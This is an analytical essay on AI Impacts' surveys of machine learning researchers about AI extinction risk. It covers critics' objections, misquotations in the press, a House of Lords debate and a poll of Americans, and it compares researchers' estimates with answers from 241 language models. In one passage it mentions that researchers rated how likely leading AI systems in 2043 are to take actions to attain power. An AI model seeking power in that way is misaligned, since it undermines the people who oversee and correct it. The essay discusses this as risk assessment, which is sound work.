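Some researchers object to the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey and declined to take it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that some questions tell respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He says people could use almost any result from such questions to support alarming conclusions.

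This is a fair criticism of one of the 5% figures, because the question about "extremely bad" long-run effects is conditional on HLMI. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 40% chance of ever existing, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it does, puts the risk from HLMI at 2%, so it would be wrong to quote their 5% as the overall risk.

The direct questions do not have this problem, because respondents who doubt that HLMI will ever exist can lower their answers. The median for the general version was still 5%. Dietterich's objection could apply indirectly, because the direct questions come near the end, after respondents have spent time imagining HLMI. But respondents as a group thought HLMI was more likely than not by 2047, so assuming that it will exist would make little difference for many of them.

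Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the survey and later regretted it. He objects that it invites speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism, and that it is unclear what the imagined AI can do or when it will exist. A question about the total risk has to leave the mechanism unspecified, or it would miss some of the ways the catastrophe could happen. But this means that two people can answer 5% while thinking of different events, and neither has to check whether their scenario is coherent.

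Naming a mechanism would not necessarily lower the estimates, though. Respondents gave higher answers to the control version, which includes a mechanism, at least roughly. AI Impacts also asked how likely some leading AI systems in 2043 were to have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait whose median answer was below an even chance. Many arguments that AI could cause extinction depend on that trait, so it would be useful to know whether the people who gave high extinction estimates also expected it.

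### Whether a rough guess is better than none

Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and AI Impacts does not ask them to justify their numbers. Grace largely accepts that the forecasts are unreliable, but argues that they are often better than the unstated guesses behind policy.

The tournament results give this defence some support. Educated members of the public did worse on the resolved questions than the median participant, by 1.82 standard deviations. The median of the participants' forecasts was also about one standard deviation better than individual forecasts, because many individual errors cancel out. But this median did not beat a simple formula that extended existing trends. And a median can't remove an error that most people share, as the forecasts of AI progress show.

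For extinction, there is no trend that a formula could extend and no trustworthy model to replace experts' guesses. Grace says she would prefer such a model if one existed. Dietterich wants funding for careful assessments of each risk and benefit, and Grace also favours more analysis. They disagree mainly about whether the guesses are worth collecting in the meantime. Legislators who see no need for special precautions at least have a reason to explain why their own guess is lower than the survey median of 5%.

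## How the argument is used and received in public

In public, people usually reduce the argument from expert opinion to one sentence with a number from one of AI Impacts' surveys. Whether that sentence uses the evidence fairly depends on how well it matches the question researchers answered.

The philosopher Toby Ord used the surveys early and fairly carefully in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk. He reports that half the respondents in 2016 saw at least a 5% chance that the long-term impact of artificial general intelligence would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". He then asks in how many other fields the typical leading researcher would see a one in twenty chance that the field's ultimate goal would be extremely bad for humanity.

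Ord keeps the "e.g.", which shows readers that the answer could cover outcomes short of extinction. He also treats the 5% as a view about what happens if the field reaches its goal, which fits the survey's instruction to assume that HLMI will exist. "The typical leading researcher" is an overstatement, since only 21% of the authors contacted responded, and publishing one conference paper doesn't make someone a leader in the field. Answering his question about other fields would also require similar surveys of, for example, virologists. Without them, it is hard to tell whether 5% is an unusual answer or a typical one for researchers asked about disaster.

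### "Half of AI researchers"

Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) made a much bolder version of the argument in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, published in the New York Times on 24 March 2023. They asked readers to imagine boarding a plane after half the engineers who built it had warned of a 10% chance of a crash. They wrote that a 2022 survey had questioned "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", and that half of them gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from future AI systems.

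The control version, which asks about human inability to control future AI, is the only one where exactly half of respondents (81 of 162) gave 10% or more. "Over 700" is the number of people who answered any part of the survey. AI Impacts invited them because they had published at NeurIPS or ICML, not because they were top academics or worked at leading companies. The essay mentions disempowerment but leaves out the general version, which is closer to its own wording and had a median of 5%.

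Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, quotes two less exact versions, one from Harris's website and one from an article in *Time* by physicist Max Tegmark. Both attribute the view to half of AI researchers instead of half of those who answered the survey, and both mention only extinction.

Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (not the Margaret Mitchell who criticized the choice of venues) fact-checked the claim and pointed out that only 81 people had given 10% or more. Communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt quotes her in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* and calls the claim false. When journalist Kara Swisher raised the small number of responses with Harris, he replied, "Don't trust one survey," according to The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI*.

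Grace answers the complaint about sample size in AI Impacts' FAQ. AI Impacts chose at random who saw each question, so those who answered one version are an unbiased sample of all respondents. With 162 people, a share of 50% has a random error of about 8 percentage points either way. Sundin's "response rate of 4 percent" is misleading because he divides the 162 answers by all 4,271 people contacted, although AI Impacts meant to show the question to only some of those who took part.

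The number has held up better than its critics suggested. In 2022, 559 people answered AI Impacts' question about the long-run effects of HLMI, and 48% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. In 2023 the share was 51% on the control version of the question, which four times as many people answered. So "about half of respondents" is accurate for some of the questions, but extending it to "half of AI researchers" still means guessing about the large majority who did not respond.

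Sundin also makes a fair point about how writers select results. In the 2022 answers on long-run effects, 50 people gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 50% or more, but 110 gave an extremely good outcome a chance that high, so a writer could have drawn a cheerful headline from the same data.

The comparison with a plane is harder to defend than the number. Aircraft engineers have past failures to learn from, so the analogy makes it seem obvious that expert opinion tracks the risk, which is the premise that most needs support.

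### Five percent in the headlines

When the results of the 2023 survey came out in January 2024, news outlets mostly reported the median. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* gives a 5% chance that "uncontrollable" AI will wipe out humanity. This combines two survey questions, since the one about loss of control had a median of 10%. It also leaves out disempowerment, which both questions included. The article does quote the researchers' warning that such predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth.

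The headline of Felton (2024), *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, is more cautious, but the line beneath it puts the researchers' odds "overall" at around 5%. Readers could easily mistake that for an average or a figure the researchers agreed on.

These errors distort the finding in different directions. Leaving out disempowerment makes the finding sound more frightening than it was, while presenting 5% as the collective view hides the many respondents who gave far higher numbers and those who gave zero.

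### In Parliament and in a book

The 2022 survey was still in use in 2026, although the 2023 survey had far more respondents. On 29 January 2026, in a UK House of Lords debate on an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, Lord Strasburger said that a majority of researchers in the 2022 survey gave at least a 10% chance to superintelligent AI causing an outcome as bad as human extinction (Hansard, 2026). AI Impacts has now also published its 2024 results, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

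No version of the question produced a majority. The share was 48% on the question about long-run effects and exactly 50% on the control version, and neither question mentioned superintelligence. But the mistake hardly affects his case, because he also said that even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry. Someone who reasons that way would want a moratorium whether the median was 10% or 5%. He does need the researchers' answers to show that the real risk is at least 1%, which is again the tracking premise.

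In the same debate, Lord Tarassenko pointed to disagreement among experts about how close superintelligence is. Geoffrey Hinton thinks it is close, Yann LeCun thinks it is a long way off, and Tarassenko placed the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind between them. He thought a moratorium would be unenforceable and preferred a commission that would consult people with this range of views.

*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the survey more accurately. It gives the 48% figure and the exact words "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". It describes the respondents as 738 conference attendees, but they were authors, and only 559 of them answered that question.

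Most of the page consists of quotations from well-known scientists who are worried. Unlike survey respondents, they were selected for their views, so the quotations show that serious people hold this view but not how common it is. The page mentions LeCun only as a fellow winner of Hinton's prize and leaves out his opinion. According to a footnote, the experts' probabilities may be nowhere near reality, and readers should take them as experts reporting an emergency. That is a reasonable way to use rough numbers, as long as readers also hear from experts who see no emergency.

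Individual estimates also let people choose a convenient figure. The supplement quotes Hinton as putting the risk above 50%, while Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports his estimate as 10% to 20%. The two can be consistent, because someone may personally think the risk is high but state a lower figure after allowing for colleagues who disagree. But a campaigner who quotes only one will give a quite different impression depending on which they choose.

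Readers may also doubt a named expert's motives. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. According to Axios, many people saw the statement, made weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as either a public relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Such statements are less informative if the company gains from them, since its staff might make them even if the danger were small. Most survey respondents have less to gain from an alarming answer, although they probably know less than Hubinger about the most capable systems.

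### Funding and attention

Critics have also questioned AI Impacts' own motives. In Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt lists its backers, including Open Philanthropy, Effective Altruism Funds and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. She notes that its fiscal sponsor is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, and quotes Grace's view that AI seems "decently likely to literally destroy humanity". She compares letting such a group study AI safety to letting an anti-vaccine activist study vaccine safety.

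Grace replies in the FAQ that money for this work has been easy to find, so AI Impacts has little reason to please its funders. Much of the money is used to pay respondents, which is meant to reduce non-response bias, and she thinks it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing that bias and then feel obliged to introduce the same bias elsewhere. She also told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI driving humanity extinct, and that opinions within AI Impacts vary more than people think.

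This deals with the suspicion that the team distorts its results for money, but not with the subtler influence of funders worried about extinction, who will tend to support people who want to ask about it. That can affect which questions get asked without anybody acting dishonestly. Still, the surveyed researchers chose their own answers, and AI Impacts publishes the anonymized data, which Weiss-Blatt used for her own analysis. She also took the lack of peer review in 2023 as a bad sign, but a journal has since published a paper covering both the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

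Critics also complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. Tim van Erven, the respondent who regretted taking part, told Scientific American that people use such vague ideas as a "smokescreen" for more mundane and urgent problems. Weiss-Blatt's examples are deepfakes, bias and cybersecurity. Some IT professionals in IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) likewise found questions about catastrophe less productive, but Grace called the 5% result "totally bad news".

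Grace says that a survey about existential risk need not exclude other concerns, and that together these concerns are a reason for care. The questionnaire supports her, since half the respondents in 2023 answered questions about risks such as misinformation and inequality before it first mentioned extinction. More than half of those asked thought misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern. Much of the narrowing of focus to extinction happened afterwards, when editors chose which result to put in the headline. Weiss-Blatt does not measure how much attention the extinction figure takes from other problems, so the size of the effect is unknown.

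Grace's main defence is that the surveys refute the belief that nobody in AI is worried. This is a good reason to publish the answers, but it gives less support to the slogans, which present the numbers as if they were reliable forecasts.

### A test on the American public

AI Impacts has also tested whether the argument persuades people. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a 2024 poll in which Grace and Nathan Young surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Each participant gave a probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to "go extinct or be substantially disempowered", read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a probability again.

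In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The argument from expert opinion was the least effective argument at raising estimates. Grace found this interesting because people constantly point to that argument in public.

A commenter on the post suggested an explanation for the argument's poor performance. The argument tells readers that experts give a probability of, for example, 5%, but the median participant had started at 11%. Someone at 11% might lower their estimate because of anchoring, the tendency to move towards a number one has just seen, or because they believe the argument and trust the experts to be better informed.

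AI Impacts could separate the two explanations by showing some participants an irrelevant 5%, such as a sales tax rate, just before the second question. If their estimates also fell, anchoring would be enough to explain the result. The existing answers can be used for a rougher check on both explanations, because under either one, people who began below 5% should have moved up.

The ranking is weak evidence because few people saw each text. Participants saw one of eleven texts, so if the groups were about equal, roughly 45 people saw each one. At the average rates, nine would have raised their estimate and seven would have lowered it, so a few different responses could reorder the list. People also gave substantially lower starting probabilities when they chose from buttons showing ranges. Grace calls the poll "small and scrappy" and says it involved no careful analysis or error checking.

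One of the eleven texts was a control that argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third from last for raising estimates of the risk of catastrophe, but third for being compelling. Some participants may have found it compelling as an argument about music. Even so, the control scored much like the real arguments, so the poll is weak evidence about which of them is best.

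The argument also did badly with a very different audience, the readers of LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. They voted on the ten arguments, and one commenter was surprised that expert opinion ranked as the least compelling. Another replied that AI experts had a terrible record, and that five years earlier one could have argued from a near-consensus of experts against the risk. Experts' past forecasts of AI progress give some support to the claim about their record. The claim of a near-consensus fits the surveys poorly, because the median researcher already gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome in 2016 and 2% in 2019. A simpler explanation for the low ranking is that these readers already knew the other arguments, so expert opinion added less.

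### The answer from language models

A growing number of people ask chatbots such questions. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 large language models from 33 developers the general version of the 2023 question, word for word. The median answer was 10%, twice the researchers' median. The middle 90% of the models' answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers.

Kauk ran each model five times and averaged the results, which narrows the spread a little. His reliability figures imply that single answers would have had a standard deviation of roughly 6 percentage points instead of 4.6. The researchers' answers had a standard deviation of 23 points, so the models still agree with each other far more closely than the researchers do.

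The similarity of the models' answers is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 independent people would be, because the models learned from overlapping collections of human writing. Those collections probably include the surveys, the news coverage and perhaps the question itself. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk notes that more may have done so in reasoning he did not analyse. The models are like the followers of Goldman's guru. They would probably still have answered about 10% if researchers had published the same estimates in a world where the risk was negligible.

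The typical estimate rose from 7% for models costing $0.03 per million input tokens (the units of text a model reads) to 13.2% for those costing $16, which fits less neatly with the idea that models simply echo what they have read. More expensive models are usually more capable, so they might have a better basis for their answers, but they might also just have absorbed more of the literature on AI risk or been trained differently in how to talk about it. More reasoning barely changed the estimates, which is some evidence that the models don't work the number out when asked.

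Kauk suggests testing whether models still give the same estimates when trained without the published ones. Until somebody does that, adding the models to the list of experts would be double-counting. Feedback is also a risk, because people who ask several chatbots will get roughly 10% from each and may conclude that experts agree, when the researchers who answered the same question were deeply divided.
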